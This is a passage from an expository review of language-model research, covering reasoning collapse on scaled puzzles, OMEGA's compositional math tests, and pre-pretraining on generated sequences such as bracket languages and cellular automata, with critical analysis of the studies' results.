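| 6 | 63 | 90% | 52% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | 4% |

Independent errors would reduce accuracy too little to explain why a model that is nearly perfect at 5 disks collapses at 7 or 8. Errors that build on one another can cause such a collapse even if the model's method stays the same. The sudden drop is therefore not good evidence that the model has stopped reasoning.

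Another of the paper's findings fits this explanation. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. If models fail because they make slips in a long series of moves, telling them the method shouldn't help much. Shojaee and colleagues found the result surprising, since following a method should be easier than discovering one. *LEAD* (2026) can separate the two problems. It also gives the model the method, but in one condition the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, so errors can't build up over a long text.

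Accumulating errors don't fully explain the failures. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are exactly the solution for 10 disks, because the player must first move the top 10 disks to the third peg. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and failed before the 50th with 12. The size of the puzzle seems to have changed how the model approached it from the start. Accumulating errors are an even weaker explanation for River Crossing, where Claude made its first mistake after about four moves.

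Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them. If so, the puzzles partly measure familiarity. They present the puzzles as a way to avoid contaminated benchmarks, but they also say that standard programs for solving the puzzles are probably in the models' training data. This also weakens Lawsen's test with 15 disks, because a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a common textbook exercise that a model could write from memory.

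### Puzzle tests in 2026

Newer models still fail when such puzzles become large enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. It reported high accuracy on small puzzles and sharp declines beyond a certain size, often of more than 50 percent. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

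Their explanation assumes that a model with a genuine method would get worse gradually, while one that relies on surface patterns would fail abruptly. The arithmetic above contradicts this, and so does their own paper, which estimates the chance of solving a Tower of Hanoi puzzle as p raised to the number of moves and notes that this leads to a sharp collapse. Their finding that models fail on large puzzles can still be correct, but the shape of the decline doesn't show why they fail.

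Mistakes in the written steps are more informative than the score. Utsho and colleagues describe models that lost track of the puzzle's state or broke its rules. A model that makes legal moves until a single mistake has a different problem from one that never applied the rule about agents and actors, even if both score zero.

### New combinations of skills

OMEGA tests whether models can go beyond familiar mathematics in ways other than doing more steps. Its 40 problem generators cover areas such as algebra, geometry and combinatorics. Sun and colleagues used them to test leading released models and to fine-tune Qwen models with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on generated problems gives the last stage of training a known distribution, so any change in the score has a known cause, though it doesn't reveal what a model learned in pretraining.

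The **exploratory** tests use harder problems from the same generator. For example, a model trains on counting the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, then has to count them in a 12-sided polygon.

The **compositional** tests combine skills that the model practiced separately. In one example, the model trains on finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on finding roots of polynomials. In the test, it must find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

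In the **transformative** tests, a familiar strategy becomes impractical. For example, the model might learn to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's by working through the cases one at a time. The test then asks for the number of words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. Listing cases doesn't work for a general n, but subtracting the impossible words from the total gives a short solution. Unlimited letters would give 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter n times are impossible, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

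Fine-tuning clearly improved the Qwen models on exploratory tests, mostly at easy and medium levels. It helped only a little on compositional tests and hardly at all on transformative ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that models, unlike people, have difficulty combining skills they have mastered.

The compositional result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the models practiced the skills only in isolation. Ramesh et al. and He et al. found that models trained on single operations had the same difficulty, while models that practiced some combinations did much better. Some OMEGA tests also require knowledge that the fine-tuning problems don't supply. For example, problems about whole-number divisors and polynomial roots don't show that polynomials have common divisors too, so the model would need to have learned this in pretraining. As with COGITAO's grid puzzles, training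 on many different pairs of skills before testing new pairs would be more informative.

OMEGA tested released models of 2025 and found the usual decline in accuracy as problems became more complex, to nearly zero on the most complex ones. The models' written reasoning suggests several causes, which final scores alone don't distinguish. Models often found the right answer early and then spent many tokens checking it, and some abandoned correct reasoning. In other cases, they avoided tedious calculations rather than getting them wrong.

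## Pretraining on generated sequences before real data

OMEGA fine-tunes models on generated problems after they have already learned English and mathematics from other data. Pre-pretraining reverses this order. The model starts with random weights, trains on generated sequences such as balanced brackets, and then trains on real data. The finished model doesn't need to balance brackets, so the first stage is worthwhile only if it helps the model learn the real data faster or better.

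### Moving a model from one kind of data to another

The first stage is usually short. In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, it takes 500 steps, and training on English takes another 10,000.

Some of what the model learns in the first stage is useless in the second. A language model looks up each token's vector in an embedding table, and its output layer turns the last vector it computes into probabilities for the next token. If entry 57 stood for a closing bracket in the first stage and stands for "river" in the second, its old vector doesn't help. Hu and colleagues still carry over all the weights. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) resets the embedding table and output layer to new random values and keeps the layers in between.

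The experimenter also has to decide whether to reset the optimizer, the routine that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights, between the two stages. Many studies do, which discards the optimizer's running averages of recent changes. This can distort the usual control, in which ordinary text replaces the generated sequences in the first stage. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that resetting the optimizer between the two stages of a text-only run made the final model worse. They recommend training the control without a break, which earlier studies did not do.

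### Token efficiency

Training on generated sequences takes computing time too, so a fair measure has to count them. Hu and colleagues compare models that reach the same loss on English. Suppose a model needs y₀ tokens of English without a first stage, but only y tokens after training on x generated ones. The gain in token efficiency is

gain = 1 − (x + y) / y₀.

In one example, ordinary training takes 10,000 steps, while a model that first trains for 500 steps on a formal language needs only 6,000 steps of English. Every step processes the same number of tokens, so the gain is 1 − 6,500/10,000, or 35 percent. Ignoring the generated tokens would inflate it to 40 percent. Each step on the formal language replaces (10,000 − 6,000)/500 = 8 steps of English. If the first stage had needed 4,500 steps to produce the same saving, the gain would have been −5 percent, because training on English alone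 would have taken fewer steps.

The formula leaves out the compute needed to find a good first stage. Hu and colleagues point out that this search takes a lot of compute, because testing each setting means pretraining another language model.

### From music to crossing brackets

The idea goes back at least to *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020), in which Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found that pretraining models on music, Java code and parentheses helped them with human language. According to Hu and colleagues, a 2023 follow-up by the same two researchers found that context-sensitive languages helped most. Context-sensitive grammars, whose rules may depend on neighboring symbols, can describe both nested and crossing pairs, while context-free grammars generally can't describe crossing ones.

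This finding was puzzling because transformers can't learn every context-sensitive language. Hu and colleagues propose two conditions for a useful first language. It should have a hierarchical structure like that of human syntax, and a transformer should be able to learn it from short strings and still handle longer ones. They test the second condition with C-RASP, a small programming language that can count symbols and compare the counts. For every language that C-RASP can define, some transformer recognizes it, and earlier work suggests that transformers trained on short strings of such a language also handle longer ones.

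To check k-Shuffle Dyck, in which bracket pairs of different types may cross, a program needs only one count per type, and its memory grows with the logarithm of the string's length. To check k-Dyck, it must also store the order of the open brackets, because the most recently opened one must close first. After 100 opening brackets of 64 types, storing the order takes 600 bits, and the memory needed grows in proportion to the string's length. C-RASP programs work by counting, so they can define k-Shuffle Dyck but not k-Dyck with two or more types.

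Hu and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights first on one of these languages and then on English web text. For each formal language, the table gives the results for the best of four first-stage lengths. The controls, which used random integers or extra English in the first stage, trained on them for 500 steps.

| First stage | Hierarchical | C-RASP can define it | Loss on English | English steps saved per step |
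|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.780 | – |
| One bracket type | yes | yes | 3.760 | 3.0 |
| k-Dyck | yes | no | 3.743 | 3.6 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | yes | yes | 3.741 | 7.2 |
| Copying, as in 123123 | no | no | 3.792 | −0.3 |
| Random integers | – | – | 3.798 | −6.0 |
| More English | – | – | 3.754 | 6.7 |

The results support the first condition better than the second. All three hierarchical languages helped, and copying did not. But k-Dyck, which C-RASP can't define, ended with nearly the same loss as k-Shuffle Dyck and a lower loss than the single bracket type, which meets both conditions. k-Shuffle Dyck's advantage was needing only 500 steps to reach this result, half as many as k-Dyck.

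In the last row of the table, each step of English in the first stage saved almost seven steps of English in the second. This is surprising, because a first-stage step can hardly have taught the model seven times as much as a second-stage step. Part of the saving probably comes from the two-stage procedure itself, which gradually raises the size of the weight changes at the start of each stage. The procedure can't be the whole explanation, because using random integers in the first stage made the model worse.

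Another control shows that the bracket rule matters. Hu and colleagues generated strings that matched k-Shuffle Dyck's frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but did not follow its bracket rule. Pretraining on any of these worked less well than pretraining on k-Shuffle Dyck itself, although matching triples worked better than matching pairs, and pairs better than single tokens.

Other tests give mixed evidence that brackets teach a model something about language. BLiMP tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability. Training first on k-Shuffle Dyck raised accuracy from 71.0 to 71.8 percent, a gain smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 1.1 points. The gain was clearer when a text repeated a list of words and the model had to predict the second copy. Loss on that test fell from 3.393 to 3.297, compared with 3.354 after extra English.

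### A third fewer tokens

In a larger experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on 1.63 billion tokens of English. A second model, trained first on about 30 million tokens of k-Shuffle Dyck, reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, including those 30 million. This is a 33 percent gain in token efficiency (1 − 1.10/1.63).

The improvement in the finished model is much smaller than that figure suggests. Stern and colleagues put the reduction in final loss at about 0.6 percent, or about 2 percent in perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so closing even a small gap can take hundreds of millions of tokens. Stern and colleagues also cite a 2026 replication that found the gain in the original setup but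 not consistently for other model sizes, languages and ways of splitting text into tokens.

Hu and colleagues tested whether models reuse what they learned from brackets. After the first stage, they searched for the half of the attention heads that best preserved the model's predictions on brackets. They then trained the full model on English, switched off the other half and measured how well it still predicted English. The model did better with the selected heads than with randomly chosen heads or the rejected half, though not as well as with all its heads.

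This is good evidence that the heads that matter most for brackets later matter for English, but it doesn't show that they perform the same function in both. Heads that learn something early may stay important regardless of what they learned. Repeating the search after a first training stage on random strings would test this.

### A new automaton for every sequence

Lee and colleagues use cellular automata because their complexity is easy to adjust. Their automaton is a 12 × 12 grid in which each cell has one of ten states, and a cell's next state depends on the 3 × 3 block around it. The rule is a small random network, as in the automata of Veitsman and colleagues, but here each sequence gets a new one, so the language model can't rely on memorized rules. The generator turns each 2 × 2 patch of cells into one token, giving a vocabulary of 10⁴ = 10,000 tokens.

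The program filters out runs that are too simple by compressing each one with gzip, a common file compressor, and keeping only those whose compressed size is more than half the original. The first stage uses 164 million tokens. The table gives the final perplexity of models with 1.6 billion weights after training on web text, mathematics or code.

| Second stage | No first stage | Automata | k-Dyck | Web text first |
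|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 |
| OpenWebMath | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 |
| CodeParrot | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 |

The models reached the baseline's final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast, which means they needed up to about 38 percent fewer tokens, including the generated ones. On one collection of web text, the improvement in perplexity grew from 4 percent for the model with 1.6 billion weights to 6 percent for a 3-billion-weight model trained on 98 billion tokens. Training first on automata sequences also worked better than training first on almost ten times as much ordinary text.

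The gains on reasoning tests were smaller and less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent, and single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8 to 4.4 percent. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score for finding at least one correct answer in four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent, but the single-attempt score was 15.0 percent, compared with 15.4 for the baseline.

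Which automata worked best depended on the data used in the second stage. Runs that gzip shrank to between 30 and 40 percent of their size worked best for code, while runs that stayed above 50 percent worked best for web text. The code itself is also more compressible than the web text. Gzip shrinks the code to about 32 percent of its size and the web text to between 60 and 70 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest matching the generator's complexity to that of the target data. This is plausible, but a pattern across so few kinds of data is weak evidence for a general rule.

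After pretraining on generated sequences, resetting the attention layers to new random values did more damage than resetting any other group of weights tested. Before training on real data, the pretrained models also had 22 times as many attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern as models with random weights. These heads help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier, whether it comes from an automaton or from English.

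### A better starting point for the baseline

Stern and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of web text. Pretraining on automata first improved perplexity by 5.4 percent, less than the 8.6 percent that Lee and colleagues report for their best model of that size. But reducing the standard deviation of the initial embeddings from 1 to 0.02 improved the perplexity of the model trained only on web text by 9.0 percent. With the new embeddings, pretraining on automata made no distinguishable difference.

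In this experiment, the first stage mostly made up for a poor starting point. Stern and colleagues did not look for the best number of automaton tokens with the new embeddings, so the comparison may somewhat understate the benefit of the automaton data. They also did not test whether the 6 percent gain in the model with 3 billion weights would survive the same change.

They then tuned both the starting values and the length of the first stage for models with 336 million weights. With 50 or 100 million tokens of English, k-Shuffle Dyck and automata both still helped, but with 1 billion tokens neither beat the best baseline. The generated sequences therefore teach the model something useful that it can also learn from more text.

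In these experiments, the first stage added computing time to the training on English. When Stern and colleagues fixed the total computing time and gave between 1 and 10 percent of it to generated sequences, no first stage produced a lower loss than training on text alone. This was true even when the text was limited to 100 million tokens and repeated during training. A model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens didn't benefit either. The token-efficiency formula also counts generated tokens among the tokens used, so these results are hard to reconcile with savings of a third or more, unless those savings are measured against a weaker baseline.

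### From brackets to molecules

Datasets of measured molecular properties often contain only hundreds or thousands of examples, so chemistry is a natural place to try pretraining on generated sequences if it helps most when real data are scarce. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with about 44 million weights in three stages. The model filled in hidden tokens in generated sequences, then did the same for 250,000 real molecules, and finally learned to predict a measured or calculated property.

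The molecules are written in SMILES, a notation in which acetic acid is CC(=O)O. Parentheses mark branches and nest as in k-Dyck, while matching digits mark rings, and their pairs may cross as in k-Shuffle Dyck. The researchers froze the embedding table at random values during the first stage, so the model could learn only in the layers it kept. The table shows the change in prediction error compared with a model that skipped the first stage, so negative numbers are improvements.

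| First stage | Lipophilicity | QM9, 1,000 molecules | FreeSolv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | −4.8% | −1.9% | −2.6% |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | −3.5% | +0.7% | +12.4% |
| Shortest paths in a graph | −1.7% | +0.3% | +3.1% |
| k-Dyck | −1.3% | −0.8% | +5.7% |
| Cellular automata | −0.3% | +1.5% | +11.2% |

The largest improvement, 4.8 percent on Lipophilicity, is about 90 percent of the improvement from a released model pretrained on some 100 million molecules. But it comes from three fine-tuning runs whose spread overlaps that of the baseline, and the researchers chose the first-stage settings using results on other molecules from the same dataset. The smaller gain on QM9 stands out more clearly from the variation between runs. FreeSolv has only 642 molecules, and the released model did 12 percent worse than the baseline there, so the dataset is probably too small to support a conclusion.

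Pretraining on string reversal helped most, although the task looks nothing like chemistry. Models pretrained on the bracket languages or the graph task did better on real molecules at first, but the model pretrained on reversal caught up within a few epochs (complete passes through the data). Resemblance to the target data was therefore a poor guide to which generator would help.

Friedemann and colleagues looked for the cause in simpler experiments without the second stage. Shuffling the tokens within each generated sequence removed the benefit for all five tasks, so the benefit depends on the order of the tokens and not just their frequencies. The benefit on QM9 shrank steadily as the number of labeled molecules grew from 1,000 to about 108,000.

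Too much training in the first stage made results worse. With 32 bracket types in k-Dyck, 6,000 steps reduced the error on Lipophilicity by 10.6 percent, but 24,000 steps, by which point the model had almost perfectly solved the bracket task, raised it by 2.9 percent. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with English. For both bracket languages, keeping only the attention weights prevented the harm, which suggests that the feed-forward layers had become too specialized.

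### Installing a chosen prior

Brackets and automata supply general structure that may not suit the next task. An experimenter who knows what the task is like can choose a generator to match. Lindemann (2025) does this in *Enhancing Structural Inductive Biases of Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Semantic Parsing and Beyond* with finite-state transducers, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read one symbol at a time, write output and move to their next state.

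A transducer can, for example, change the letter "c" to "s" before "e" and to "k" before other letters. When it reads "c", it writes nothing and enters a waiting state. If the next letter is "e", it writes "se" and returns to its normal state, and if the next letter is "a", it writes "ka" and does the same. This turns "cell" into "sell" and "cat" into "kat".

Lindemann trains a transformer to reproduce the behavior of a family of transducers, then fine-tunes it on the real task. Since a program can create and run transducers with very little compute, the first stage can cover many possible rules, and the model only has to learn from the real data which one applies. The model's internal vectors tracked the transducers' state changes, although training never explicitly required this.

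In a second application, pretraining on generated syntax tree transformations improved the model's ability to translate sentences with new structures into formal representations of their meaning, an ability that COGS tests. The choice of family also limits which tasks the generated data can model. A transducer has a fixed number of states and can't keep track of unlimited nesting, so it would be a poor model for a task that depends on deep recursion.

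### A generator as the whole prior

In all these studies, training on real data still changes the model's weights. A prior-fitted network trains only on generated data. Its weights stay fixed when it processes real data, so it has to infer the pattern from its input.

Suppose a generator tosses a coin to choose between two languages. One always writes "abab" and so on, and the other picks each letter at random from "a" and "b". The string "abab" has probability 1 in the first language and 1/16 in the second, so after reading it, the probability of the first language is 16/17. The next letter is "a" with probability

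16/17 · 1 + 1/17 · 1/2 ≈ 0.97.

The best predictions for a generated sequence come from Bayesian inference, which weights each language's prediction by how well that language explains the text so far. A network trained on many sequences from the generator would get the lowest possible loss by making these same predictions, so it learns to approximate them without being given the formula. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022) and *TabPFN* (2023) established the method on tabular data.

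Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, apply pretraining on generated sequences to text. They trained a model with about 300 million weights on 150 billion bytes of generated data, in which each sequence comes from a new artificial language. Each language is a network of 8 to 32 nodes that hold numbers between −1 and 1. At each step, most nodes compute a new value from several others by a random equation, with a little noise. Some nodes change only every 2, 4 or up to 64 steps, which creates long-range dependencies. The signs of eight nodes give the eight bits of the next byte.

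The model then processed Wikipedia articles in six languages. The loss on each byte is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to that byte, so a uniform guess among the 256 possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits. After a million bytes of context, the loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. These losses aren't directly comparable across languages, because a Chinese or Hindi character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

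Because of the noise, the generator could in principle produce any string of bytes, including a Wikipedia article. Moving from generated data to Wikipedia is therefore technically a density shift, even though the generator would almost never write an English sentence. With a generator this broad, we learn almost nothing about how familiar a test is from knowing that it lies within the support of the training distribution.

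The same model compressed six other kinds of data better than gzip and the stronger compressor PPMd. It needed 1.54 bits per byte for source code (PPMd needed 1.82) and 4.18 for speech (PPMd needed 4.90). On DNA it needed 1.94 bits, barely better than guessing among the four letters, which takes 2 bits. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich don't report this comparison for Wikipedia, so it is unclear how much better the model is at human language than a program that adapts to repeated strings.

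Results on number sequences also need a baseline. When the model predicted whether each successive whole number was prime, its loss was 0.28 bits per number at around one million. A predictor using only the frequency of primes would have a loss of 0.37 bits. Ruling out even numbers would reduce that to about 0.30, and ruling out multiples of 3 as well would reduce it to about 0.25. The model may have learned little more than to rule out even numbers. Its results were more impressive on the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, which looks random to any test that compares pairs of terms. Its loss on that sequence fell to 0.04 bits per symbol, compared with 1 for guessing.

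Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the generator's training settings according to how well the resulting models predicted natural language, so the model's prior was tuned to suit real text although the model never trained on any. They acknowledge that even after a million bytes, about 200,000 English words, it predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models do. They propose training on real text and generated sequences together, but haven't tested this.

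## What carries over from generated sequences

A lower loss on English shows that pre-pretraining helped a model, but not what the model learned from the brackets or automata. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which predict different results in further tests.

### Four explanations

Hu and colleagues favor the view that grammar carries over. A model that has learned to match brackets may come to expect dependencies between distant words, such as agreement between a subject and a verb separated by a clause. If so, pre-pretraining should make the model better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and generators with a hierarchical structure should help more than those without one.

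Another possibility is that the model learns retrieval, meaning it finds a particular earlier token and uses it again. This would help with English whenever a name from a previous paragraph comes up. If this explanation is right, scores should improve on tests that depend on earlier text, and any generator that trains the model to do this should help, whether or not it is hierarchical.

A third explanation is that the benefit is stored in groups of attention heads that form in the first stage and keep working in the second. If so, the benefit should survive when the experimenter transfers only the attention layers and resets everything else. This explanation is compatible with both grammar and retrieval, since attention heads could do either job.

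Finally, the first stage may simply leave the weights with a better size or spread for further training. If so, even random sequences might help, and the gain should shrink when the baseline gets better starting values. Stern and colleagues saw this with automata.

### From 500 million to 7 billion weights

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested these ideas on a much larger scale than Hu and colleagues. Their first stage lasted 500 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, and the second usually lasted 10,000 steps, or about 21 billion. They compared five kinds of first-stage data:

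- k-Shuffle Dyck.
- MP-Struct Core, a bracket language with extra markers that show which opening bracket each closing one matches.
- The cellular automata of Lee and colleagues.
- Set, in which the model copies a list without its duplicates, so that 1 2 2 becomes 1 2.
- Ordinary text from the second-stage data, as a control. The model did not see these passages again.

For the second stage, they used four published mixtures of pretraining data. They tested k-Shuffle Dyck and the control with every mixture at three model sizes, for 12 combinations of mixture and size. The table shows, in percentage points, how much k-Shuffle Dyck changed the average score on ten benchmarks of reading, science, common sense and word prediction.

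| Mixture | Web text | Code | Mathematics | 500M weights | 1B weights | 3B weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | +0.3 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| Marin | 92.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% | +1.4 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| SmolLM3 | 79.8% | 12.0% | 3.0% | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| OLMo3 | 76.9% | 7.1% | 3.4% | +0.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

The control changed the average by only −0.2 to +0.4 points at each model size, so the extra training steps can't explain the gains from brackets.

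These results come from single runs, except for the 3-billion-weight model trained on Marin, for which Yamaguchi and colleagues used three random seeds. The gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so at least in this setting the benefit was not an accident of one run.

The advantage also lasted through longer training. The experimenters trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of C4 and of Marin, and a 7-billion-parameter model on 75.5 billion tokens of Marin. The models trained first on brackets were ahead in all 14 comparisons. At 7 billion parameters the average lead was 0.6 points, about half as large as at 3 billion on the same data. The larger model had seen fewer tokens per parameter, so its size may not explain the smaller lead.

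On Marin, the 3-billion-parameter model trained first on bracket sequences scored 62.3 percent after 63 billion tokens, while the baseline scored 62.0 percent after 84 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that the first model needed at least 21 billion fewer tokens. Subtracting the tokens used in the bracket stage leaves a difference of about 20 billion, a 24 percent gain in token efficiency. This figure is rough because the 0.3-point gap between the scores is smaller than the differences between baseline runs with different seeds.

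The failure on OLMo3 remains unexplained. The smaller share of web text isn't the cause, because reducing Marin's share to the same 76.9 percent and adding mathematics left the gain at 2.0 points. OLMo3 also contains 12.6 percent academic PDFs, which the researchers did not test separately. The baseline's average score stayed at about 43 percent on OLMo3 between 500 million and 3 billion weights, while it rose by 5 to 7 points on the other three mixtures. Something in the OLMo3 mixture or its preparation therefore seems to have held back every model, with or without pre-pretraining.

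Yamaguchi and colleagues also conclude that pre-pretraining helps only if the second stage includes web text. When they removed web text from Marin, leaving 82 percent code and 18 percent mathematics, the gain fell to 0.2 points. But the benchmarks are in English, and a model trained almost entirely on code and mathematics is poorly prepared for them. Lee and colleagues found that automata lowered perplexity on code and mathematical text, so the small gain probably reflects the choice of benchmarks more than a failure of pre-pretraining without web text.

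### Grammar or retrieval

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the grammar explanation with BLiMP, the benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. For retrieval, they used texts in which a list of nouns appears twice. They averaged each score over six checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from the second half of training, and called a change stable if its average was larger than its standard deviation across them.

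With k-Shuffle Dyck in the first stage, BLiMP accuracy rose in 9 of the 12 combinations, but only one of these gains was stable. Loss on the retrieval texts fell in all 12, and the drop was stable in 7. The one stable BLiMP gain is doubtful because it came from the 1-billion-parameter model trained on OLMo3, whose baseline scored lower on BLiMP than the baseline half its size. The control gained almost as much in that setting, and the Dyck-trained model's benchmark average fell.

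Counting stable results favors the less noisy measure, and BLiMP is very noisy. In half of the combinations, the change in BLiMP score at the final checkpoint was in the opposite direction from the six-checkpoint average. Averaging the published figures over all 12 combinations is a fairer comparison.

| First stage | Ten benchmarks | BLiMP | Loss on retrieval texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.015 |
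| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.2 | +0.7 | −0.055 |

The average gain on BLiMP is close to the 0.8 points that Hu and colleagues reported, so a small improvement in grammar is still possible. But ordinary text produced nearly the same gain on BLiMP and almost none on the other benchmarks, so better grammar is an unlikely cause of the benchmark gains. On the retrieval texts, by contrast, brackets had almost four times the effect of ordinary text.

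The grammar explanation could still be right if brackets speed up the learning of grammar at first but make no difference once the model has trained on enough English to learn it anyway. A prior helps most when a model has trained on little data, and even the earliest checkpoints in this analysis came after about 10 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues' largest model trained on only 1.63 billion tokens of English.

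The evidence for retrieval also has a weakness, because the researchers followed Hu and colleagues in averaging the loss over the whole text, not just the second copy of the list. If the second copy makes up a tenth of the text, an average drop of 0.06 could mean that loss on its nouns fell by 0.6 and nothing else changed. It could also mean that the model predicts every word slightly better, which would have little to do with retrieval. Comparing the loss on the first and second copies would distinguish these possibilities, because both contain the same nouns.

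The benchmark scores are similarly ambiguous. The gains were most consistent on ReCoRD, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which all depend on a preceding passage. This fits the retrieval explanation, but a model that had improved at predicting text in general would also do better on LAMBADA, for example, where the task is to predict a passage's last word.

Retrieval and benchmark scores also don't always improve together. One of the three Marin seeds had slightly worse retrieval loss but gained 1.9 points on the benchmarks. After 100 billion tokens of C4, the bracket model was 1.6 points ahead on the benchmarks, slightly behind on retrieval and 15.5 points behind on BLiMP. On OLMo3, the 3-billion-weight model improved on the retrieval texts but gained nothing on the benchmarks. Retrieval is the better-supported explanation of the two, but a lower loss on these texts is neither necessary nor sufficient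 for a higher benchmark score.

### Why removing duplicates hurt

Yamaguchi and colleagues also compared the four generated tasks at 3 billion weights. The table shows the change from the baseline, averaged over the four mixtures.

| First stage | Ten benchmarks | BLiMP | Loss on retrieval texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
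| MP-Struct Core | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Set | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Automata have no nested structure but worked about as well as brackets, which is further evidence against the grammar explanation. The researchers argue that the three helpful tasks all require finding a specific earlier position. A closing bracket must match an opening one, and a cell's next state depends on particular cells in the row or grid before it. Set, they say, only requires the model to track which numbers it has seen.

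This distinction is hard to maintain. A model can determine which brackets may close in k-Shuffle Dyck by keeping a running count for each type, without looking back at earlier positions. But Set does seem to require looking back. Given the list 7 3 7 5 3, a model that has written 7 3 must find its place in the list, skip the repeated 7 and copy the 5.

Results from smaller models also suggest that Set can improve retrieval. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers first on a generated task and then on a retrieval test (*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*). In the test, the model reads 30 marker-value pairs, then sees one marker again and has to give its value. Models with random starting weights got about 11 percent right. Models that started with only the attention layers trained on Set averaged 89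 percent, although the results varied widely between seeds.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found that Set also helped with ordinary data. It was one of the three best tasks tested, along with sorting a list and merging two lists without duplicates. After a first stage of 2.1 million generated tokens, a small model needed 55 percent of the usual amount of C4 text to reach the baseline's loss. It needed 67 percent for code and, with a somewhat longer first stage, 86 percent for mathematics.

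The same task therefore helped in one study and did serious damage in another. The training differed in several ways.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Inputs of 8 to 64 tokens | Documents of 2,048 numbers |
| First-stage tokens | About 2 million for the C4 result | About 1 billion |
| Tokens that count toward the loss | Answer only | Every token |
| Embedding table before the second stage | Reset | Kept |

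Any of these differences could matter. If the longer documents draw their numbers uniformly from the 999 available values, about 1,300 of the 2,048 tokens are random input that no model can predict. A loss that counts every token would then train the model mostly on noise. The first stage was also about 500 times as long, and Friedemann and colleagues found that too much training on generated sequences can turn a benefit into harm.

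The spread of the scores suggests a problem with the training. After Set, the benchmark average had a standard deviation of 6 to 9 points between checkpoints, compared with 0.3 to 1.2 points after k-Shuffle Dyck. A bad starting point could make scores vary this much, but a lack of retrieval practice wouldn't obviously do so. The drop of 7.2 points is therefore weak evidence for the retrieval explanation. Repeating the large experiment with short lists and a loss computed only on the answer would be a better test.

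The savings Jiang and colleagues report also call for some caution. The C4 baseline trained on only 655 million tokens and had no warm-up, meaning its weight changes started at full size instead of increasing gradually. A first stage could have helped partly by making up for this. The benefit continued in their models with up to 1.3 billion weights, trained on up to 10.5 billion tokens. The scaling study makes it more plausible that some generated sequences help even with much longer training, but doesn't confirm the 45 percent saving or the value of Set.

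### Attention and feed-forward layers

Researchers can test which layers carry the benefit by keeping one kind of layer from the first stage, giving the others new random weights, and training the whole model on the new task. Shinnick and colleagues found that keeping less sometimes works much better. For models that had first learned to copy sequences, transferring only the attention layers gave 99 percent accuracy on the retrieval test, compared with 19 percent for transferring all the weights. Apparently, the attention layers had learned something useful for finding earlier tokens, while the feed-forward layers had become too specialized in copying.

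Other skills depended on other layers. Pretraining on a cellular automaton raised accuracy on adding numbers with their digits reversed from 76 to 91 percent, but only if all the layers carried over. With the feed-forward layers alone, accuracy was 71 percent.

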